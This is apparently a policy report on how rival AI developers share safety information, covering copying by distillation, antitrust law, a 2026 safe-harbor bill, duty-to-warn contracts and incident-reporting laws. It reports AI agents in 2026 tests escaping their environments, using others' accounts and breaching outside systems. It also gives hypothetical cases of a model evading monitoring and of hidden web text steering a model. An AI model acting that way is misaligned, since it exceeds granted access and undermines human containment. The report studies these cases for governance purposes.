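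The Forum treats adversarial distillation as both a safety problem and a commercial one. A copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and if the copier releases it for download, the original developer cannot block misuse.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying. But on June 4 Meserole told a House subcommittee that, because of antitrust law, the members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He added, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The transcript is in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026).

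The two accounts are compatible if detecting distillation and countering it are different activities. Anthropic could help OpenAI detect it by sharing the network addresses or patterns of questions it had linked to a copying campaign, which OpenAI could then look for among its own customers. Countering it might require the companies to act together, for example by refusing the same customers or limiting access to new models at the same time, because a copier blocked by only one company could turn to another. But competitors who jointly refuse customers or restrict supply run a much greater antitrust risk than those who exchange warnings.

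The agreement's permitted uses fit this explanation. They allow a company to improve its own systems for detecting unauthorized access or misuse, but none of them mentions joint action against a customer.

A cautious conversation about how to identify distillation still sounds like less than a working exchange of evidence. Perhaps the members compared general methods but not customer data, or Bloomberg's sources overstated how advanced the cooperation was. Meserole also had a reason to stress the legal obstacles, because his written testimony asked for clearer guidance on distillation. *Just Security* goes further and states that American companies "are not collaborating with each other to stop" the copying. Its authors had helped develop a bill to ease the antitrust limits, so they too had a reason to stress the lack of collaboration.

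By June 2026 the companies had probably shared some information about how to spot distillation but not planned a joint response, at least through the Forum. They may have talked more freely elsewhere, since Meserole was careful to speak only for the Forum.

Distillation may also make rivals wary of one another. Anthropic had already accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, and if Anthropic fully explained how it detects copying, OpenAI and any other reader would learn what to avoid. So even when the same party is copying several members' models, each member has a reason to describe what it caught but say little about how it caught it.

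### Did a common adversary bring the rivals together?

China's copying of American AI "has begun to turn foes into friends", according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security research institute in Washington. The timing supports this view. Anthropic and OpenAI were quarreling over advertising and the Pentagon in early 2026, but within weeks they were reportedly helping each other catch Chinese copiers.

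The incentive model predicts this kind of sharing, because a developer loses little by warning others about an attacker and benefits if the warning keeps a cheaper competitor from catching up. Meserole told the subcommittee that foreign developers used to take 12 to 18 months to match American models and now took about 4 to 6, and he thought distillation was part of the reason. *Just Security* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar but smaller change in cybersecurity skills, with downloadable models 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026. Neither figure isolates the effect of distillation, because the developers that were catching up also did their own research.

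But a common adversary doesn't fully explain why the channel exists. The Forum began work on the agreement around March 2024, and FDD dates the first allegations of Chinese distillation to January 2025. When the problem became urgent, the three companies already had a legal framework, a secure way to exchange files, and staff who knew one another. That preparation explains why they could talk during a feud in 2026, though the common adversary probably explains what they chose to discuss. If Anthropic and OpenAI had needed to negotiate a new agreement that spring, they might have failed, as they did when they tried to agree on testing each other's models.

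Cooperation against distillation is also weak evidence that rivals will share other safety information. Stopping copiers protects all three companies' sales, so they might have cooperated even if the copied models had been harmless. And like the insurers that pool fraud reports, they are exposing someone else's wrongdoing rather than their own mistakes.

### Where accidents fit

None of the Forum's three categories explicitly includes accidents or near misses, though a member could report parts of an accident under another heading. If an agent escaped from a test environment, for example, the hole in the environment might count as a flaw, and the agent's skill in finding it might count as a capability of concern. But the published terms do not cover other details, such as how long the escape went unnoticed or which warning signs the staff missed. Another developer might need those details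 to detect a similar accident of its own.

The Forum recommends voluntary channels for near misses, but they are not among the categories of the voluntary channel it runs. Members may exchange them anyway, and the unpublished text may allow for it, but outsiders have no evidence of either.

### How rivals learned of the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real outside systems during tests. The table shows when the public first heard of each company's case and who outside the company could have known earlier. The final row is based on Constantin's reconstruction, which put Google last by about seven weeks.

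| Developer | First public word | Outsiders who knew earlier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 16, from Hugging Face, the company its agents had entered; July 21, from OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | July 30, from Anthropic | Irregular and the affected organizations it could reach, from July 27 |
| Meta | August 5, from Meta | Irregular, from late July |
| Google | September | Irregular, from late July |

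Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, gave the first public warning on July 16, when it announced that an AI agent had attacked it. It did not know whose model was responsible, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. Rivals could have learned from the first post that such an attack was possible, but only from the second that it had begun in a developer's safety test.

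OpenAI's announcement was very useful to Anthropic because it showed what to look for. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23 and found possible cases the same day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, so Anthropic was unlikely to notice them by chance.

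An incident report can therefore be much more useful to a competitor than the mutual tests of 2025, which by OpenAI's account mostly confirmed what it already knew. In the incentive model, b is large when a report describes a kind of accident that the recipient has not thought to check for.

OpenAI probably did not give Anthropic a useful private warning before July 21. Anthropic says the public announcement prompted its review and mentions no earlier notice. OpenAI's own security team had noticed the unusual activity, but OpenAI did not publish the date, so the length of any delay is unknown. The companies did share some information later. ITPro reported that Anthropic used evidence from OpenAI to strengthen its test environment.

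Anthropic's report also shows how developers can use incident reports to compete. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI Anthropic's "bitter rival", yet Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other developers to review their own tests. It then listed how its own incidents differed from OpenAI's, mostly to its own advantage. For example, OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to get out, while Claude had gone through a connection that someone had left open by mistake. The comparison may have helped readers understand the risks. It also showed other developers that a competitor could use their candid reports to make itself look better.

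The testing company Irregular provided a more private route for information about incidents. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on July 27, three days before publishing them, and Irregular began its own investigation. Late that month, Irregular warned the developers whose models had breached outside systems during its tests. Meta's case also arose at Irregular, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026). A finding at Anthropic may therefore have helped Meta and Google learn about their own incidents without any of the three contacting each other. But this does not show that Irregular told any developer about another's case.

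Most people outside these companies who learned about Meta's incident probably learned about it first from the press. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's statement on August 5, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) attributed the confirmation to a spokesperson. A rival could learn from such reports that it should check its own tests, though not necessarily how to fix them.

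Regulators did little to spread the news. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI policy research institute. OpenAI notified authorities in the EU, but there is no sign that other developers learned of the incident from those authorities. GovAI concludes that the public heard about the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government testers.

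A later case did go to the government first. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House's AI task force then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Reports would go to federal officials, so rivals would benefit only if those officials passed the lessons on.

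### Did the investigations punish candor?

Investigators in the United States and the EU soon turned to companies that had disclosed incidents. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and had also sent such demands to people at other AI companies, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

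The European Commission had reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their testing by mid-October, according to The Next Web in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

One objection is that such inquiries teach companies to keep quiet. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company D in legal trouble and lost business, while hiding it costs H if someone finds out, which happens with probability q. If it considers only these costs, the company will disclose when

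D ≤ qH.

If a hidden incident has a 25% chance of being discovered, disclosing it is worthwhile only if getting caught would hurt the company at least four times as much. Investigating companies over incidents they announce themselves makes disclosure more harmful to them. Such investigations encourage disclosure only if regulators also get better at finding hidden incidents or punish concealment much more severely.

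This objection fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on its systems, so OpenAI might not have been able to hide its role for long. But the two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything until it told them, so Anthropic might have been able to keep its incidents secret, although Irregular also knew of them. If the inquiries discourage anyone, it will probably be a company that could keep its incidents secret.

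So far there is little evidence that the FTC's inquiry has led AI companies to disclose less. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, after the inquiry had begun that summer, though it may not yet have known what the FTC wanted. We also can't tell from one disclosure what other companies decided to withhold, and the effect may take longer to appear.

Those who favor investigations can answer that voluntary disclosure was late and partial. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI added that its models had also used other people's accounts on four outside services during the same incident, and a few more in other tests. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had disclosed a fourth incident and judged the models' behavior misaligned, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*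 (2026). Google's case became public weeks after the others, and the May visa applications did not become public until October.

Not all of these delays reflect a lack of candor. Anthropic published its first three incidents within a week of finding them, so most of the delay since April arose because it hadn't noticed them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's later additions may show that they kept investigating and corrected themselves. Both invited outside reviewers, including METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. But GovAI notes that the voluntary investigations were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered, which gives regulators a good reason to ask for records.

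This evidence supports outside scrutiny more strongly than it supports the claim that scrutiny has already silenced developers. A company that decides for itself what to investigate can miss or omit something important even when it means to be honest. Regulators could reduce the risk that scrutiny makes companies less open by treating those that report incidents promptly more leniently than those that hide them, much as the FAA does for pilots who report their own mistakes.

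The inquiries could do more harm to private warnings between rivals than to public announcements. A company's lawyers can check an announcement before it is published, but a quick message from one safety team to another may contain guesses and admissions. If OpenAI sent Anthropic such a message, both companies would have a copy, and an investigator could demand it from either. Staff might then phone instead, which would deliver the warning but leave colleagues without a written record of the details.

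## Does competition law stop rival developers from sharing safety information?

Competition law probably does not stop one AI developer from warning another about a flaw. Agreeing with a rival to delay a release is much riskier, and exchanging test results before a release falls somewhere in between. These are inferences from general American doctrine, because no court seems to have ruled on safety sharing between AI developers. Even where sharing is legal, cautious lawyers can keep staff from talking, and they have more reason for caution after an alliance breaks down.

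### Why a rupture changes the legal position

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) applies to partners as well as rivals, but partners can more easily justify sharing information. If two companies have a joint venture or a license, courts usually judge the exchanges it reasonably requires as part of the whole deal. If Microsoft is about to sell an OpenAI model, it has an obvious reason to examine that model before release. If the license ended, the same examination would give Microsoft an early look at a competitor's product, with no joint business to justify it.

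Open hostility makes a secret cartel less plausible, but it also makes any legally doubtful agreement riskier to join, because each company holds the other's emails and may want to use them against it. Competition authorities often spare the first cartel member to confess, which gives a company with a grievance another reason to report its former partner.

### Warnings, test results and delays

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat agreements that almost always harm competition, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the party bringing the case to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by improving their products, and their opponent can reply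 that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

Suppose Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that works on OpenAI's models as well as its own, and tells OpenAI. A court would probably apply the rule of reason. The warning contains nothing about prices, customers or release plans, and it helps OpenAI make a safer product, so a plaintiff would struggle to show harm to competition.

The risk is greater if the two companies exchange evaluation results for models they have not yet released, though the rule of reason would probably still apply. If Anthropic learned that OpenAI's next model was weak at coding, it might postpone its own upgrade or charge more for it. Customers would then lose out even though the companies had agreed only to exchange results. The companies could reduce the risk by exchanging only results about dangerous capabilities and keeping them away from staff who plan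 products. The testing contract that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned in 2026 excluded unreleased models, which would have avoided much of this problem, though there is no evidence that antitrust was the reason for the exclusion.

Finally, suppose both companies agree to hold back their next models for three months. Just Security warns that courts could treat coordinated limits on releases as restricting output, which is potentially illegal per se. A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

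Each company could still decide by itself to delay its model, because the Sherman Act's ban covers agreements. Agreeing to delay a model is also different from exchanging safety information, though much of the public argument in 2026 treated the two as one issue.

### Guidance that companies have lost

In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines explaining how they judged collaborations between competitors. In February 2026, under new leadership, the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines, with comments due by April 24. The FTC listed information and data sharing among the subjects that might need guidance. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the previous administration had withdrawn the guidelines "out of spite and resentment" and left businesses without guidance.

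Several research groups, including RAND, asked for guidance on AI security in the consultation. *Just Security* reported in August that the agencies had issued none. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and antitrust experts consulted for it were still recommending such guidance.

The agencies had faced a similar problem with cybersecurity. They found that some companies were reluctant to share information about threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust, and in April 2014 they said in a joint statement that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. But the statement did not bind state authorities or private plaintiffs, who can also bring antitrust cases. Congress therefore passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they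 exchanged certain information or helped each other for cybersecurity purposes.

The 2015 Act may already protect some warnings between AI developers, such as one about hackers trying to steal a model, but *Just Security* argues that it does not cover the newer risks from AI models themselves. Congress passed the Act for ten years, let it lapse in the autumn of 2025 and revived it that November with a temporary extension. A company that wants to rely on it in December 2026 would therefore first need to check that it is still in force.

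Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. *Just Security* objects that both often take months. That delay is a serious problem for a researcher who has just found a dangerous flaw, but less so for companies setting up a permanent channel. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year preparing its sharing agreement, so it could probably have waited a few months for a letter. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that existing law leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

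### What the 2026 bill would protect

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an antitrust safe harbor, a rule that protects specified kinds of cooperation between competitors from antitrust claims. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six risks that companies could discuss or work on together. The examples in the table are invented.

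| What AI might do | Warning that could qualify |
|---|---|
| Threaten national security after China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distills or weaponizes it | Accounts that a Chinese developer is using to copy a model |
| Give substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A jailbreak that produces instructions for making a pathogen |
| Seriously disrupt critical infrastructure | An agent that can take over a water plant's controls |
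| Substantially weaken people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down | A model that found a way out of its test environment |
| Improve itself, or help other AI improve, in a way that creates one of the risks above | A model that retrains itself to avoid monitoring |
| Be open to unauthorized access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries | A hidden flaw in training data that many developers use |

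The definition covers AI's potential to cause harm, including during testing, so a near miss could qualify. The Forum's agreement is less clear, because its published categories do not explicitly mention near misses. But the bill would leave out much of what OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025, such as hallucination. Developers could still exchange those results, but only under ordinary antitrust law.

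The bill also requires companies to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though an insubstantial part of the action may have another purpose. A short warning about a jailbreak should easily meet this requirement, but a broad cross-evaluation might not, because it can reveal both a danger and a competitor's commercial weakness.

The bill would protect a company that receives information only if it used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. As written, this condition applies to the recipient, so a sender would not lose protection if a former partner misused a warning. But the bill gives the sender no new way to punish misuse, so the sender would still need a contract to do that.

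The exemption would be an affirmative defense, so a company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to raise it and prove that it qualified by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The bill would therefore help a company win a lawsuit but not necessarily avoid one. It would also give companies more reason to keep written records. If Anthropic's safety team phoned OpenAI's and kept no notes, Anthropic might find it hard to prove years later that they had discussed only a covered risk.

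The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. The bill sets no maximum length for the delay. The notice would be confidential, so customers and smaller competitors might not know about the agreement.

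Despite the exemption, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to stop conduct that violated antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were likely to increase AI security risks overall. Two developers might increase overall risk, for example, by delaying models that hospitals needed to find flaws in their own software.

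The bill's protection for information sharing would not cover exchanges of price or cost information, market allocation or boycotts. The bill deals only with antitrust, so it would not keep a warning out of an accident lawsuit or a consumer protection investigation. It also does not override confidentiality terms that former partners have signed.

### Where the bill stands

Schiff and Banks first filed a version on July 13, 2026, as an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the text after *Senate Resolution 801*. The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which left it available for a later vote. This version protected exchanges of information to coordinate a delay. The separate bill that followed on July 23 also explicitly protected agreements to delay.

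Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill in mid-July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. In September, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the antitrust proposal had become part of the bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Neither account shows that the final bill will include the exemption.

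By October the defense bill had two versions, one from the full House and one from a Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On November 17 Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill. The exemption was therefore not law in mid-November, and its fate was still unconfirmed in early December, so it is safer for developers to plan without it.

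### The European position

The EU bans agreements whose purpose or effect is to restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors), exchanging commercially sensitive information can break this rule by itself. Even a one-way disclosure can be enough, because the recipient will presumably take the information into account in its own plans. A narrow technical warning should cause little legal difficulty, but sharing results that reveal an upcoming product could cause more.

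An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful in the EU if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies. The guidelines suggest precautions such as limiting who sees the information or passing it through an independent third party.

Technical cooperation can break competition law when it becomes an agreement to hold back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the others. An American exemption would not protect AI developers from a similar case in Europe.

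### The dispute over an exemption

People who want an exemption say that fear of antitrust law is a central reason AI developers don't cooperate. Meserole made this argument in testimony about distillation. *Just Security* reports that staff at leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. It quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, these lawyers would allow little contact between ordinary employees at rival companies.

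Much of this evidence comes from people who wanted the law changed or clarified. Company staff may also find it easier to blame lawyers than to admit that they do not want to help a competitor. Still, the claim that competition law discourages sharing is plausible, because a similar fear led to the 2014 cybersecurity statement.

OpenAI publicly disagreed. Lehane said at his September 2026 briefing that the three companies in the safety talks did not need an antitrust waiver, Claims Journal reported. Three days earlier, Amodei had asked for an exemption so that competitors could slow AI development together. The two positions are easier to reconcile if Lehane was thinking of warnings and joint research rather than a coordinated slowdown. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters,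 but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Critics fear that established companies would use safety as an excuse to form a cartel. Ferguson, giving his personal opinion on the day of Lehane's briefing, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his argument that the regulations would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would then let the existing companies stop competing with each other. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

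Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks. The critics' case is strongest against agreements to delay, particularly secret ones, and much weaker against jailbreak warnings, which do little to help companies raise prices or keep out startups.

Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought technology might soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies could revise guidance more easily. The Chamber had asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so their answers do not show that they would oppose protection limited to information sharing.

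Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state could let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. Under a doctrine dating from 1943, federal antitrust law does not apply to private conduct that a state clearly authorizes and actively supervises. Because the state must supervise the conduct, this approach would suit a planned program better than an urgent call between two safety teams.

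### How much of the silence does the law explain?

The timing suggests that antitrust is not the main reason former partners stop talking. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, but the Forum's members signed their sharing agreement three months later, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. Relations between the two companies changed when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in August 2025 and again when they returned to safety talks in 2026, but antitrust law did not change either time.

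It is also hard to blame antitrust law when a developer hides an accident from the public, because publishing its own account requires no agreement with a competitor and so carries little antitrust risk. A developer that tells neither the public nor its rivals about a near miss probably has another reason, such as embarrassment or fear of lawsuits. This argument is weaker for details that would help attackers, such as a working jailbreak, because a developer can't safely publish them and may have to choose between warning others privately and not warning them at all.

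Antitrust law probably explains more of the silence between developers when the subject is unreleased models or joint action against distillation, or when junior staff would be talking informally. In these cases the legal risk is greater, or employees need a lawyer's permission before they can speak.

Even a good safe harbor might not be enough to restore sharing. In the earlier example from the incentive model, sharing after a rupture cost a lab 9 per period, and it would resume only if the cost fell to 7. Removing antitrust risk would therefore restore sharing only if that risk accounted for at least 2 of the 9. The 2026 bill would probably remove only part of the risk, because companies would still have to prove that they qualified.

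Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that supports the bill, said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". But the bill would not require them to share information, so a developer could still lawfully keep a near miss from its former partner.

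## Which arrangements could keep safety information moving after a break?

A duty to warn, written into the original license, is the arrangement most likely to get safety information to a former partner within a day. Reporting laws are harder to escape, but they send information to governments rather than to rivals. Outside auditors, a planned industry standards body and publication could get information to companies that have no contract with the developer. In 2026, warnings passed between rival AI developers through both publication and a shared tester. No public record shows the other arrangements doing this, and how they would work after a break can only be inferred from their terms and from other industries.

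An invented example makes these arrangements easier to compare. Alder builds an AI model, and Birch serves a copy of it to its own customers under license. The companies fall out and the license ends on March 1, 2027, but Birch has six months to move its customers to another model. On the morning of Thursday, March 4, Alder's engineers discover that text hidden in a web page can make the model switch off a customer's security software. Nobody has been harmed so far. Alder can repair its own copy by Saturday, but Birch is running the old version and does not know about the fault.

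Without any arrangement, Birch finds out about a flaw in the model when Alder chooses to tell it or when an attacker strikes. Alder has some reason to speak up, because people would partly blame it, as the model's maker, for an attack on Birch's customers. But it might also hope those customers will switch to its own repaired version.

### A duty that outlasts the license

Alder and Birch could have settled this when they signed the license. Drug companies write duties to exchange safety reports into their contracts. A similar duty that lasted only for the term of Alder and Birch's license would have ended on Monday, three days too early. For AI, an obligation that continues after the license ends might look like this.

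| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Events covered | Each company must warn the other of any fault, incident or near miss that could lead a covered model to cause death, serious injury or major damage, or to escape human control. The duty covers every version that either company still offers. |
| Deadline | The first notice is due within 24 hours of discovery, even if the cause is unknown. Technical details are due within 72 hours and a full written account within 30 days. |
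| Named contacts | Each company names a safety contact and two deputies, and at least one of them must be reachable at any hour. |
| Permitted uses | The recipient may use a warning to protect people, to test or repair AI systems, or to meet a legal duty. It may not use the warning for sales, marketing or product planning. |
| Duration | The duty continues until two years after both companies have stopped offering the model, however the license ends. |
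| Disputes | An arbitrator whom the companies choose in advance decides urgent disputes within 48 hours. The company that has the information must send it first and argue afterwards. |

The staged deadline addresses a complaint from the Frontier Model Forum, which warns that deadlines for incident reports are often set as if the company already knew the root cause. Companies then send unreliable reports or struggle to comply. Under the draft, Alder can send two sentences on the first day and explain the fault later.

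The events are harder to define. The Forum also warns that vague sharing rules can give people too much information of little value. If Alder sent Birch every odd answer its model gave, Birch's staff might overlook the one that mattered. But a definition that required actual harm would leave out the fault in the example, so the draft defines events by what they could cause.

A few more contract terms would close some legal gaps. In most contracts, a serious breach by one side lets the other stop performing, so Alder might argue that Birch's unpaid bills release Alder from its duty to warn. The contract should make that duty independent of every other term. It should also bind any company that buys Alder or Birch, and let both companies warn authorities and endangered customers despite their confidentiality terms. It could state that a warning is not an admission of fault, though that would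 not stop an injured customer from using the warning in court.

Under this clause, Birch's safety contact would hear about the fault by Friday morning. Birch could stop its copy from reading web pages over the weekend and repair it once the details arrived on Sunday.

The clause can work without goodwill, but only if Alder obeys it, and Birch would have no way of noticing that a warning had been withheld. Intel kept a much larger secret from AMD for years. An outside auditor could check each company's incident log once a year, and the contract could set in advance a sum owed for each withheld warning. In the incentive model, withholding saved a lab 8 per period after the rupture. If the auditor caught half of the withheld warnings, the sum would have to be at least 16 to offset that saving. The companies may not be able to agree on a sum that high, because American courts usually enforce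 one only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment.

Companies also have to sign the clause before they need it. OpenAI and Anthropic failed to complete a testing contract in 2026, which suggests that such terms are hard to settle once two labs are wary of each other. The clause suits only companies that share a model under a license, although other labs could include a similar duty in a testing agreement.

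### What the reporting laws require

Incident-reporting laws apply however well the companies negotiated their agreements. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed in March 2026. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

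In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others, sets out how to do this. The code is optional, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

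| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Certain deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm involving a frontier model; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe | The same | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe the incident happened | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on severity |
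| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets |

Both states count harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Both require developers to report an incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

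The EU's shortest reporting deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organization, notes that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to require a report.

None of these laws would clearly require Alder to report the fault it found on March 4. Nobody has been harmed, no attacker has broken in, and the model was following hidden instructions rather than deceiving its developer. In a similar decision about a real case, California officials found that the Hugging Face incident did not meet their threshold.

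Suppose instead that Alder discovered the fault because an attacker had used it against a hospital on Alder's own service and hurt a patient. If this counted as a loss of control over the model, Alder would have to report to New York by Sunday, March 7, and to California by March 19. It would have to tell an authority by Friday if the danger to life continued. Birch would still not hear from anyone.

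A report to an authority helps a rival only if the authority passes it on. California may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York may send its reports to other government bodies. Neither state's law lists other developers as recipients or requires officials to warn companies that serve the same model.

Rivals may eventually learn something from the annual summaries. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's first is due a year later. Both states' summaries must combine incidents and remove names. An attack in March 2027 would first appear in the summaries due in January 2028, about ten months later, and they might not include enough detail for Birch to recognize its own model.

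A former partner would find the EU's reports more useful if it could read them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, says the reports must describe the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action. Developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code also calls for developers to give outside companies and users a clear way to report incidents to them. If Birch had found the fault instead, it could have used that channel to tell Alder, even during a quarrel.

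State law would require less of Birch. Both states require a developer to report incidents involving its own frontier models, so a company that only serves someone else's model probably has no duty to report. Birch could still file a report as a member of the public, but officials do not have to review reports from the public.

The penalties may also be too small to persuade a developer with a strong reason to stay silent. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for its first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. If officials caught a quarter of all unreported incidents, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $250,000. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a frank report could easily cost such a company more than $250,000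 in lost sales. But a company that conceals an incident also risks its reputation, and the European Commission can demand information, access to a model or even a recall.

Confidentiality should make companies more candid, because their rivals and the press can't read their reports. The European Commission has also said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

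Reporting laws might discourage private warnings. New York's 72-hour reporting period can begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A detailed warning from a rival could start that period, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the developer not receive one. The Frontier Model Forum advises lawmakers to avoid rules under which taking part in an information-sharing group triggers a duty to report. The risk is smaller for near misses, because they usually don't have to be reported.

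New York's officials may be able to fix some of this without a new law. The RAISE Act lets them consider further reporting or publication rules, and it mentions information about what follows an incident and "sharing plans and protocols". For example, they could ask each large developer how it would warn companies that serve its models. The Act also requires large developers to give the state a point of contact and two substitutes, so officials would know whom to call at Alder, and whom to warn at Birch if it were also a large developer.

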